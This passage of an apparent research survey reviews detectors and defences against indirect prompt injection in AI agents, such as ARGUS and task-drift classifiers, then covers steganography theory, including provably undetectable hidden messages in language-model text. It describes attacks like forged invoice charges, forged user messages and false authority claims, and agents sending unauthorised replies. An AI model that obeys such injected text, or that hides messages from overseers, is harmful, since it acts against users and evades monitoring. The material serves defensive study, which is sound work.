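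The loss of clean utility varied greatly between kinds of task. At α = 0.05, clean utility stayed at 56% on the banking tasks but fell from 50% to 12% on the travel tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing α separately for each use, which requires the operator to have realistic test tasks.

They also tried a method that takes less computation and doesn't use paraphrasing. It slightly changes the 2,048 numbers that represent a malicious sentence, in the direction that makes CAD's network most likely to miss it. The changed numbers may not match any real sentence. The trade-off between security and utility was nearly the same.

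### Measuring how the document changes the model

A detector can also examine how a document affects the model. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that instructions are too hard to define in advance, because they have no fixed form and models differ in which ones they follow. The researchers instead look for task drift, a change in what the model is about to do after it reads the document.

Their detector records the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. It does this once when the model has read only the user's request and again when it has read the request and the document. Each time, it takes the activations at the last token, where the model has processed everything before it. The detector then computes

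change = activations(request and document) − activations(request)

A simple linear classifier uses the change in the model's last-token activations after it reads a document to decide whether the document contained an instruction. If the user asks who won a football match, the activations should still reflect only that question after the model reads a match report. If the report also contains a command to translate a poem, the activations will reflect that second task as well.

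The researchers trained the classifier on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested it on other kinds, including malicious requests and jailbreaks. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models they tried. On the harder collection where Prompt Guard scored 0.728, the classifier scored 0.934, which rose to 0.989 after they retrained it on similar data.

One of their tests shows that the detector can respond to a sentence's role and not just its subject. They took paragraphs with an injected question on the same topic, phrased as a request for the model to answer it. For comparison, they rewrote the questions as a natural part of the text that did not address the model, along the lines of "you may be wondering what the capital of France is". Classifiers using the first layers of a small Phi-3 model could barely separate the two versions, with an AUROC of about 0.6, while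 those using the middle and later layers scored about 0.99.

### Where the model's attention goes

Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues published in 2025, uses a different internal signal. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the calculation. Attention Tracker adds up the weight that a head gives to the user's instruction, A(I), and to the document, A(D), and computes

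focus score = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

If a head gives a weight of 0.3 to the instruction and 0.2 to the document, its focus score is 0.6. If an injected command changes the weights to 0.1 and 0.4, the score drops to 0.2. The detector averages the scores of heads known to react this way and raises an alarm if the average is too low.

Attention Tracker works well on short texts. Qin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models they tested. But Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that its average AUROC over five models fell from 0.97 on short prompts to 0.57 on AgentDojo, close to guessing. AgentDojo's tools return much longer and more structured text. In the one model they examined head by head, about 42% of the attention heads shifted towards the user's instruction when an attack was present, the opposite of what Attention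 Tracker assumes.

Kawasaki and Lee built a version that gives each head its own positive or negative weight. It scored 0.94 on AgentDojo when they trained it on other AgentDojo examples, but no more than 0.65 when they trained it on different data. A classifier that read the model's activations dropped similarly, from 0.91 to at most 0.59. Unlike the task-drift detector, this classifier did not subtract the activations from before the document, so its drop doesn't show that task-drift detection would fail in the same way. The AgentDojo figures also rest on only 51 examples. Still, the results suggest that an operator should train such a detector on material like the material its own agent handles.

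### Does the model notice the command or obey it?

A model can register an injected command and ignore it. Gupta and Tembey therefore asked in October 2026 whether detectors that read a model's internals respond to the presence of a command or to its influence on the model. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. Qwen obeyed 800 of them and Gemma obeyed 569. They then measured how well five detectors distinguished the obeyed attacks, and separately the rest, from the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

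| Detector | What it reads | Qwen AUROC: obeyed / resisted | Gemma AUROC: obeyed / resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Activations at the last token, after training on clean and injected prompts | 0.64 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
| J-Lens | Concepts related to attacks that the model has formed internally | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.79 |
| Exposure probe | The model's state just before it replies, after training on whether it had met an injection | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.62 |
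| Role Confusion | Whether the model represents document text like the operator's instructions | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | The share of attention that stays on the user's instruction | 0.95 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.64 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed than attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant command produces a strong internal sign of an attack but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one produces a weaker sign and has more effect. The other three detectors did better on the attacks that succeeded, perhaps because they measure more directly how the document affects the reply.

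A defender who relies on an overall score can therefore choose the wrong detector. Across all attacks on Gemma, PIShield had an AUROC of 0.94 and Attention Tracker only 0.71. But Attention Tracker was better at detecting the attacks that Gemma followed, which are the ones that do harm.

These results come from two models and one prompt format, which clearly labelled the user's task and the external content. Attention Tracker may do much worse on long tool outputs, as Kawasaki and Lee found. The obeyed and resisted attacks may also have differed in wording or length, which could explain part of the gap. The attackers in this study revised some commands to influence the model, but not to evade the detectors. Researchers have evaded detectors of this general kind. Liu and colleagues group detectors that read activations or attention with the filtering defences that studies of adaptive attacks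 found fragile.

BASIS, a defence by Qin and colleagues, uses one classifier to estimate the probability that a document contains a command and another to estimate the probability that the model will obey it. Both classifiers use the share of attention that each head places on the instruction. BASIS refuses the input only if both probabilities are high.

This matters when the model already resists most attacks, because refusing every injected document also stops the user's legitimate task. With one of the weaker instruction templates, an open Qwen model resisted 322 of 500 injected texts in a sentiment task. A detector that refuses whenever it finds a command would have blocked all 322. BASIS blocked only 12.4% of them, but 1.6% of the 500 attacks got through and succeeded. To train the second classifier, the operator has to run attacks on the model and record which ones the model obeys.

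### Checking what the agent did

An operator who can't see inside the model can still look at its actions. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a detector, DriftNet, on the logs of AI agents, which list the tools an agent used, its stated reasons and what each tool returned. DriftNet labels every step as normal, as the point where an injection entered, as an action that served the attacker, or as an injection that the agent resisted. It also checks whether an action involves a recipient outside the user's known contacts, since forwarding a document to a colleague and sending it to an attacker can otherwise look the same.

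On its test set, DriftNet scored 0.983 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. It raised no alarm on the 218 attacks that the agents had resisted. It found the exact point of entry in 98.7% of the attacks that succeeded.

A single program generated all the logs, and a simple lookup can classify 86% of them correctly by using a regularity in the users' names and contacts. DriftNet's check on recipients can't use that regularity, but the part that reads the text might, so its accuracy on real agents could be lower. DriftNet also can't block actions, so the agent may already have sent the money by the time DriftNet identifies a fraudulent payment.

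## What happens when injected instructions are written to suit the task?

An injected instruction that suits the task is harder to filter out because it resembles the information the AI agent needs. Defences that screen for odd text or forbidden tools miss many such attacks, and the stricter ones also block ordinary work. Checking whether trustworthy evidence supports each action has worked better in tests, but it doesn't distinguish a genuine bill from a well-forged one.

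### Tasks that depend on a document

Suppose a user tells an agent to "pay my latest electricity bill". The request gives neither the amount nor the account number, so the agent has to open the bill to find both. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a context-dependent task, because the right action depends on something the agent reads during the task. A request to send $500 to a stated account is not context-dependent, because it already contains everything the agent needs.

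An attacker who can alter the bill might add a service charge payable to a second account. This is a context-aware injection, an injected instruction or false claim written to suit the task and document in which it appears. The charge looks less out of place than a command to send the user's contacts to a stranger would, because extra charges are common in bills and the agent's job is to pay the amounts due.

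Two common kinds of defence have trouble with this attack. One kind compares the agent's actions with the user's request. ToolFilter, for example, uses the request to determine which tools the agent may use. Paying a bill requires the tool that sends money, and the attacker's transfer uses the same tool, so ToolFilter lets it through. The other kind makes the agent treat everything in a document as information and never as instructions. But if the user says "do what Alice asked in her email", the agent can't complete the task without following Alice's instructions.

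### Wrong values and false conditions

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences and concluded that 34 of the defences can't support context-dependent tasks, because they let the agent act only on the user's request. The five benchmarks it examined, including AgentDojo, contained no such tasks. A defence could therefore do well on those benchmarks by making the agent ignore instructions in documents, even if this left the agent unable to do context-dependent tasks.

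In February 2026 they introduced a benchmark, AgentPI, that has five types of context-dependent task, each with an attack to match:

| What the task requires | What the attack does |
|---|---|
| Using a tool that the user has named | Makes the agent use a different tool |
| Copying a value, such as an account number, from a document | Changes the value |
| Choosing between two actions according to some condition | Gives a false report about the condition |
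| Comparing or calculating, such as finding the lowest price | Corrupts the reasoning, so that the agent picks the wrong item |
| Following the instructions in a document that the user has named | Adds a harmful instruction to the document |

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The strongest were Progent, which enforces rules about tool use, and MELON, which runs a step a second time with the user's request masked and compares the two sets of actions. With either defence, attacks that switch tools or exploit delegated instructions almost never succeeded. Both were much less effective against attacks that use changed values, false conditions or corrupted reasoning. In those attacks, the agent uses a permitted tool for the kind of action the user wanted, and only the details are wrong.

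It is hard to tell how badly the defences failed, because Wang and colleagues give most results as ranges. They report no significant improvement on these three attacks, but their summary seems to put the success rate of attacks on conditions and reasoning below 50% with a defence and above 70% without one. That would be a real reduction, but probably not enough protection for sensitive tasks such as banking.

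With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of ordinary tasks. It took about a fifth less time than the undefended agent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals. Simpler defences, such as putting markers around outside text, preserved the agent's usefulness but offered almost no protection.

### One clause in an email

The 8,400 paired emails of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian isolate one kind of context-aware injection, a false claim that the user's assistant already has permission to act. In one pair about a supplier contract, one email says that company rules have already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgments, while the other says that an automated reply would be fine. Both mention the assistant, so that word alone doesn't reveal which email is the attack.

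The near-chance results of Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 on these pairs (AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59) don't rule out a classifier that could tell the versions apart. One trained on such pairs might well learn to recognise claims of authority, but it would then also flag true claims. Whether the assistant should reply also depends on the user's request, and the classifiers were given only the emails.

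Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave the emails to two agents: Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist injections. In half the cases the user asked only for something like a summary, so the agent should not have sent any replies. In the other half the user had authorised replies. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each agent sent a reply.

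| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8 | 85.1 |
| Summary only | Claims authority | 54.0 | 88.2 |
| Replies authorised | Neutral | 97.3 | 99.7 |
| Replies authorised | Claims authority | 97.7 | 99.8 |

The false claim raised the rate of unauthorised replies by only three or four percentage points. The agents' main failing was sending unauthorised replies even when the email was neutral. SecAlign sent them more often than the original model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have taught it to resist the typical wording of injections, which these emails don't contain.

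The training also made the model less likely to warn users about conventional attacks. When the researchers asked both models to summarise emails containing injections that people had written for a public contest, neither model sent anything. But Llama 3.3 warned the user of 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign warned of only 54.6%.

A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, replied to fewer than 1% of the original emails that claimed authority. The researchers then had a second copy of the model rewrite the emails, using feedback on why each attempt had failed. With up to 45 attempts per scenario, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The attacker's first email, written before any feedback, worked in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked on models they hadn't been developed against, including GPT-5.4 (63.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%). The most common successful strategy was to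 forge an earlier message so that the permission appeared to come from the user instead of the sender. Forging the user's words therefore seems to have mattered more than learning from failed attempts.

### Does "always" follow?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* bases the claim in its title on contextual integrity, the privacy theory that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. Whether an agent should act depends on who made the request, who will receive the result, whose interests are at stake, what kind of action it is, and who authorised it.

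An attacker can forge a message to lie about who made a request, or invent a company policy to lie about who authorised it. Even if the agent gets these facts right, the attacker can still mislead it about whether the action is a good idea. For example, an email might say that an important client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting today. If that is true, confirming may serve the user well, but a rule strict enough to reject the claim when it is false would also reject it when it is true.

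The researchers turn part of this into a proof. Take two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check available to it. One is genuine, and the agent ought to act. The other is an attacker's imitation of it, and the agent ought to refuse. The agent has the same information both times, so it must act with the same probability, p, in both. Therefore

P(acts in the attack) + P(refuses in the genuine case) = p + (1 − p) = 1

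An agent that acts 10% of the time carries out 10% of the attacks and refuses 90% of the genuine requests. No policy can make both kinds of error rare, however intelligent the agent is.

But the proof doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can check and what the attacker can fake. In the example of the email that claims a department head's approval for a travel refund, the agent could tell a genuine request from a false one if it could look up approvals in a system that the attacker can't alter. An agent could similarly search the user's sent mail for a message that the user supposedly wrote.

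They answer that attackers can invent unlimited contexts, while each check covers only some claims. They expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about how people will build and use agents, and the proof neither supports nor refutes it.

The agent can also ask the user. This makes it less autonomous, and the argument is mainly about agents that decide alone, but users can prevent some errors by giving clearer instructions in advance. In another experiment, an email thread combined an internal task that the user had authorised with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of 100 scenarios, but never when the user had said that external messages needed approval. The same statement reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI similarly advises users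 to give explicit instructions rather than broad ones like asking an agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed.

Another reply is that the proof covers how many errors an agent makes but not how much harm they do. Imagine 1,000 refund requests that the agent can't tell apart, of which 990 are genuine and ten are forged. An agent that pays every request makes ten wrong payments, and one that pays none refuses 990 genuine requests. If the employer limits each refund to $50, the first agent can lose at most $500. Many employers would accept that risk, but they wouldn't let an agent transfer their savings on the same evidence.

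Better training also helps, at least when the request makes the user's aim clear. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason at each step about whether the next action follows from the user's task. An attacker can't change that task, however often they reword a document. Six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.92% of the time on average against one small open model trained this way and 3.75% against another. The test doesn't settle the argument about "always", because AgentDojo's requests mostly specify the action. If a user asks a model to pay a bill, paying a false charge on that bill can also appear to follow from the request.

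### Does trustworthy evidence support the action?

Weng and colleagues built ARGUS, a defence for such cases, and AgentLure, a benchmark to test it on. The benchmark has 40 context-dependent tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, each with eight attacks, for 320 samples in total. The attacks appear in documents, tool results, the agent's memory, skills the user has installed, or messages from other agents.

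ARGUS intervenes only when the agent is about to change something, for example by sending money or an email. For the electricity bill, it works roughly as follows:

1. ARGUS treats the user's request as trustworthy and derives limits from it, for example that the agent should pay an electricity bill and do nothing else.
2. It records what the agent reads and does, and which earlier items led to each new one.
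3. When the agent opens the bill, a language model divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. If a passage says that a company policy requires a service charge, but the agent has read nothing trustworthy about such a policy, the passage is anomalous.
4. When the agent proposes a payment, ARGUS traces the amount and the account number back to the passages they came from. The exact amount doesn't have to appear in the bill. It may be the sum of a monthly charge and a late fee.
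5. If any detail comes from an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages would support the same detail without it.
6. ARGUS checks the payment against the limits from the first step. If the payment passes both checks, it goes ahead. Otherwise ARGUS blocks it and tells the agent what to verify before trying again.

The agent can therefore pay the real bill while ARGUS blocks the false service charge.

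ARGUS keeps the anomalous passages and labels them. The label means only that a passage is not safe to use as evidence for an action. Weng and colleagues tried deleting the passages in early experiments, and the agent completed fewer tasks. Many anomalous passages are harmless unless the agent acts on them, and some help with later checks or with recovering from a blocked action.

ARGUS still relies on misfit to identify suspect passages. When the researchers turned off the labelling and treated every document as benign, the attack success rate rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, close to the rate with no defence. Removing any of the other three components raised the success rate to between 7.5% and 11.2%.

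The table compares ARGUS with eight other defences on AgentLure. GPT-4o-mini was the agent throughout, and all figures are percentages. The last column shows how often the agent completed the user's task under attack.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Clean utility | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.8 | 92.5 | 38.4 |
| Delimiters | Puts markers around outside text | 34.7 | 92.5 | 40.6 |
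| Instructional Prevention | Tells the agent not to follow instructions in outside text | 33.1 | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 18.8 | 75.0 | 22.8 |
| InjecGuard | Flags likely injections with a classifier | 12.8 | 90.0 | 28.1 |
| ACE | Makes a plan from the request alone and holds the agent to it | 11.6 | 80.0 | 35.3 |
| ToolFilter | Allows only the tools that the request appears to need | 8.8 | 65.0 | 35.3 |
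| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan and a list of expected details | 8.1 | 80.0 | 35.0 |
| ARGUS | Checks whether benign evidence supports the action | 3.8 | 87.5 | 34.1 |
| MELON | Repeats a step with the user's request masked and compares the actions | 1.6 | 65.0 | 10.9 |

MELON stopped more attacks than ARGUS, but it blocked at least one action in 35% of the tasks that contained no attack. This is probably because a genuine bill, like a malicious instruction, can lead the agent to take an action the user's request didn't specify. ARGUS blocked an action in 7.5% of clean tasks and completed 35 of the 40, two fewer than the undefended agent. It used about a quarter more tokens.

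ARGUS did not help the agent complete more of the user's tasks under attack, as the last column shows. The undefended agent's completion rate fell from 92.5% to 38.4% under attack, and with ARGUS it was 34.1%. Attackers achieved their own goals against the undefended agent in only 28.8% of cases, so many failed attacks must still have disrupted the user's task. ARGUS can stop the agent from paying a false charge, but the agent may still fail to pay the real bill.

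Weng and colleagues also tested ARGUS against people who knew how it worked. They gave the four people who had written the original attacks its full design, its prompts, and a record of how it had handled each attack. The four then rewrote the attacks to get past the component that had stopped them. The success rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, or from about 12 of 320 attacks to about 19.

Most of the increase came from messages between agents, where the rate rose from 2.5% to 15.0% (from one attack in 40 to six in 40). An agent that hands over work normally tells the next agent what the user wants and has authorised, so a false claim of authority looks less out of place in such a message than in an electricity bill.

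The researchers tested each rewritten attack only once. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, but repeated attempts worked in 96.7% of scenarios. A more persistent attacker might therefore also do better against ARGUS.

In one of the rewritten attacks, the attacker forged an entire invoice, so the only account the agent could find was the attacker's. Nothing in the invoice contradicted the payment, and ARGUS allowed it. Checking the same invoice more carefully can't solve this problem. Weng and colleagues recommend signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons with other records. For an electricity bill, the agent might compare the account number with the one on last month's bill.

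### Did blending in make the attacks more effective?

Weng and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 28.8% of the time on AgentLure, where the injections suit the task, and 38.1% of the time on AgentDojo, where they are generic. Tailoring the injections to the task made them harder to filter, but in this comparison it didn't make the agent more likely to follow them.

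Other results support the first half of that statement. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of CAD with other defences, the classifier PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. InjecGuard, a similar classifier, let 12.8% of attacks succeed on AgentLure. The second half is less certain, because the two benchmarks have different tasks and attacker goals. If Wang and colleagues' summary does report that attacks on conditions and reasoning succeed more than 70% of the time without a defence, some context-aware injections are much more effective than the AgentLure average.

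### What the AI companies report

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real prompt injection attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretexts. In one example from 2025, an email disguised as a routine follow-up about staff records told the assistant that it had full authorisation to process them. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

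According to OpenAI, filters that scan incoming text usually miss such attacks, because they have to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it. In December 2025, the company wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

The published success rates against the strongest models are nevertheless low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks, in 37 scenarios, that people wrote for public competitions. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded in 4.8% of cases against Anthropic's Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. The success rates against most of the others were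 between 24% and 53%.

These are static attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on many models. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Opus 5's results show how much the choice of attacks may matter. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that the model resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios and that 2.0% of attacks succeeded on Gray Swan's benchmark after fifteen attempts. By September, the reported results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the benchmark success rate had risen to 4.8%. Anthropic's models also ran differently in the later test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

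The risk also depends on what the agent is doing and how often the attacker can try. After fifteen attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, but only 0.3% when it wrote code. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, did far worse in a screen-based test in February. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that by the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

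Less data is available for other companies. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports an OpenAI figure from October that implies an attack success rate of about 2.9% against GPT-6 Sol, on a different test. VentureBeat found that Google's documentation for Gemini 3 gave improvements over earlier models but no absolute rates. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, uses long, realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark. It says this is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

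None of these rates separates attacks that suit the task from generic ones, so they don't show how the newest models would do on something like AgentLure. A model can also get better at resisting injections without getting better at judging authority. In Anthropic's tests of general behaviour, Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards) accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

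OpenAI responds by limiting what a successful attack can do. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer caps refunds and has the computer system flag suspicious cases. ChatGPT similarly checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. An agent that pays bills could also ask for confirmation before sending money to an account the user has never paid.

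## Can a hidden message leave nothing to detect?

A hidden message can leave nothing to detect if the sender knows exactly how probable each piece of ordinary content is. This is possible when the sender generates text with a language model, because the model calculates the probabilities. A sender who alters photographs doesn't know the exact probabilities, so the changes leave small traces that add up over many images. Trained detectors find these traces almost perfectly in tests, but some do little better than guessing on photographs from an unfamiliar source. If the intended reader is an AI system, a defender can also check whether a text helps that reader more than it helps an observer.

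### The prisoners' problem

The text that carries a hidden message can be about anything, because the message only has to reach an accomplice who knows how to read it. An attacker has less freedom in wording an injected instruction, which has to change what an AI system does.

Gustavus Simmons described this situation in 1983 as a problem about two prisoners, which Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) retell in *Provably Secure Steganography*. Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they write to each other and will put both in solitary confinement if any of it contains a code. Encryption alone doesn't help, because a scrambled letter obviously contains a code. White text on a white page wouldn't work either if the warden has a program that extracts it. They have to hide the plan in a letter that looks like any other, such as the holiday letter whose initials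 spell a name.

Postal censors in Europe did the warden's job during the Second World War. They crossed out long strings of digits and other suspicious passages. Many also deleted harmless-looking sentences at random, in case one carried a message.

### The best possible test

The warden has to decide whether a letter is ordinary or carries a message. Suppose that the two kinds of letter differ only in how often each greeting appears (the numbers are invented):

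| Greeting | Share of ordinary letters | Share of letters with a message |
|---|---|---|
| Dear | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Hi | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hello | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If the warden flags every letter that begins with "Hello", 20% of ordinary letters cause false alarms and 70% of the messages get through. The two error rates add up to 90%. No other rule gives a lower sum, because "Hello" is the only greeting that is more common in letters with a message than in ordinary letters. Flagging "Dear" as well would add 50 percentage points of false alarms and prevent only 40 points of misses.

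The same reasoning works for any two distributions:

smallest possible sum of the two error rates = 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns. Here it is ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10. If the columns are identical, TV is zero and the error rates add up to at least 1, so the warden could do as well by flagging letters at random. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof about AI agents is an example of this.

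For real letters or photographs, the table would need a row for every possible one. Nobody can write such a table, so real detectors estimate the difference from examples.

### Why small differences add up

In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed a definition of security that Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) use in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*. It measures the difference between the two distributions by relative entropy:

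D = Σ P(x) × log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

P(x) is the probability of x in ordinary content, and Q(x) is its probability in content that carries a hidden message. A hiding method is perfectly secure if D is zero, and ε-secure if D is less than ε. For the greetings, D is about 0.044 bits.

Relative entropy limits what any detector can do, because no calculation on a letter can make the two distributions easier to tell apart. Suppose the warden never raises a false alarm and misses a share β of the messages. The warden then passes ordinary letters with probability 1 and letters with a message with probability β. The relative entropy between these decisions is log₂(1/β), which can't exceed D. Therefore

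β ≥ 2⁻ᴰ

If D is 0.1 bits and the warden never accuses anybody wrongly, β is at least 2⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.93. The warden therefore misses at least 93% of the hidden messages, whatever test they use.

This protection weakens as Alice sends more letters. The relative entropies of independent letters add up, so 100 letters at 0.1 bits each total 10 bits. If the warden judges all 100 together, the bound guarantees only that the miss rate is at least 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, though the actual rate may be higher.

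The greetings show how this happens. One "Hello" is poor evidence, but the warden can count them over many letters. 100 ordinary letters should contain about 20, and 100 letters with hidden messages about 30. If the warden raises the alarm at 25 or more, the false positive rate is about 13% and the miss rate about 11%. The two rates add up to roughly 25%, compared with 90% for a single letter. With 1,000 letters and a suitable threshold, both fall below 0.1%. The errors shrink because the expected difference in the count grows in proportion to the number of letters, while the random variation grows only with its square root.

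### Hiding that no efficient test can find

Alice can avoid this accumulation by choosing among letters she might have written anyway. Hopper and colleagues analysed a method in which Alice and Bob share a secret key. The key determines a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible passage. Alice keeps composing natural continuations of her letter until one has the number she needs for the next bit of her message. Bob uses the key to read the numbers.

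If the numbers were truly random, choosing passages this way wouldn't change how often any passage appears. A warden who could recognise Alice's letters could therefore also distinguish the function from a random one. Cryptographers know how to build functions that no efficient program can distinguish from random ones, provided that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography already relies on them. The two distributions may differ, but no warden with a realistic amount of computing power can find the difference. This is called computational security, and Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs about undetectable backdoors give the same kind of guarantee.

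The proof requires some uncertainty about what Alice will write. No continuation may have a probability of one half or more, so she couldn't use a form on which every answer is predictable. The channel also includes when each message is sent. If Alice takes an hour longer to write letters that contain a hidden message, the warden can detect them from the timing alone.

Hopper and colleagues call the supply of natural passages the weakest point of their constructions. The proof assumes that Alice can return to the same place in the letter and make an independent choice each time. A person who has just rejected one sentence will probably be influenced by it when writing its replacement. The journal version of their paper proves that secure steganography is impossible without one-way functions and the ability to sample from the channel.

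### Hiding that no test can find

A language model can generate any number of continuations from the same point, and it also gives the probability of each. With exact probabilities, Alice can make the two distributions identical. Suppose the model gives "Dear", "Hi" and "Hello" the probabilities in the column for ordinary letters. Alice first encrypts her message, so that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For a 0 she writes "Dear". For a 1 she writes "Hi" with probability 0.6 and "Hello" with probability 0.4. The greetings then appear with these probabilities:

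- Dear: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50
- Hi: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- Hello: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

These are exactly the ordinary shares, so both TV and D are zero. Bob can read the bit from the greeting, but even a warden with unlimited computing power can't tell that the greeting carries one. Examining more letters doesn't help the warden, because the shares don't differ.

Mathematicians call such a matching of two distributions a coupling. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a hiding method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted bits with ordinary content. The perfectly secure method that carries the most information uses a minimum entropy coupling, which adds as little extra randomness as possible. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of it and keep the probabilities exact.

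Earlier perfectly secure methods needed simpler sources of content. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, assumed that every element of the content is independent of the others. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a method that doesn't require the sender to know the probabilities, only how many earlier elements can affect the next one. It also proves that some assumption about the source is unavoidable.

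Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their method on text from GPT-2, synthetic speech and small generated images. The relative entropy they measured was no larger than the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. It was generally many orders of magnitude higher for three earlier methods. The speech model could hide 225 kilobytes in a 30-second voicemail, enough for a compressed image.

The method isn't always practical. In its most efficient setting, it took about ten times as long as running the language model. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the method also sometimes gets bits wrong and is too slow for use with a model's whole vocabulary. But researchers are working on such problems. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 ways of hiding messages in text and 60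 ways of detecting them. They list the move from rules of thumb to provable security as one of five changes large language models have brought to the field.

The message is perfectly hidden only relative to the distribution that Alice copies. If she has always written her own letters and now sends ones that perfectly match GPT-2's output, the warden could notice that they don't read like hers and become suspicious without finding any trace of a message. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that real content is hard to model and changes over time, although this also makes the warden's job harder. The method suits Alice best where people expect machine-written text.

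### When the sender's knowledge is imperfect

No model gives the exact probabilities of photographs from a real camera. According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, nobody is likely to ever build a perfectly secure method for content this complex, since neither the sender nor the warden knows its distribution perfectly. A sender who alters photographs therefore changes their statistics slightly, and the remaining question is how much the sender can hide before the changes become detectable.

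The amount that can be hidden safely grows in proportion to the content if the method is perfectly secure, but only with the square root of the content if the method is imperfect. Sending four times as many letters therefore quadruples the safe amount with a perfectly secure method and only doubles it with an imperfect one.

The imperfect greetings in the first table show why. If Alice hides something in every letter, "Hello" appears in 30% of them instead of 20%, and the relative entropy D is 0.044 bits per letter. If she does so in a random half of them, "Hello" appears in 25%, and D drops to 0.012 bits. Halving the change cuts D to about a quarter. She can therefore send 400 letters, 200 of them with hidden messages, at about the same total risk as 100 letters that all have one (4.6 bits against 4.4).

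A sender who uses such a method for a long time has to hide less and less in each item to stay equally safe. How much a particular photograph can safely carry depends on the hiding method and on how well the warden knows what ordinary photographs look like, so the law alone doesn't determine it.

### How well do image detectors work?

In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on twelve methods that hide pictures or text in images. Each score in the table is an average over the hiding methods, and a score of 1 means no missed messages and no false alarms. SRM+EC uses hand-designed statistics, while StegNet and SiaStegNet are neural networks.

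| What the image hides | Image collection | SRM+EC | StegNet | SiaStegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
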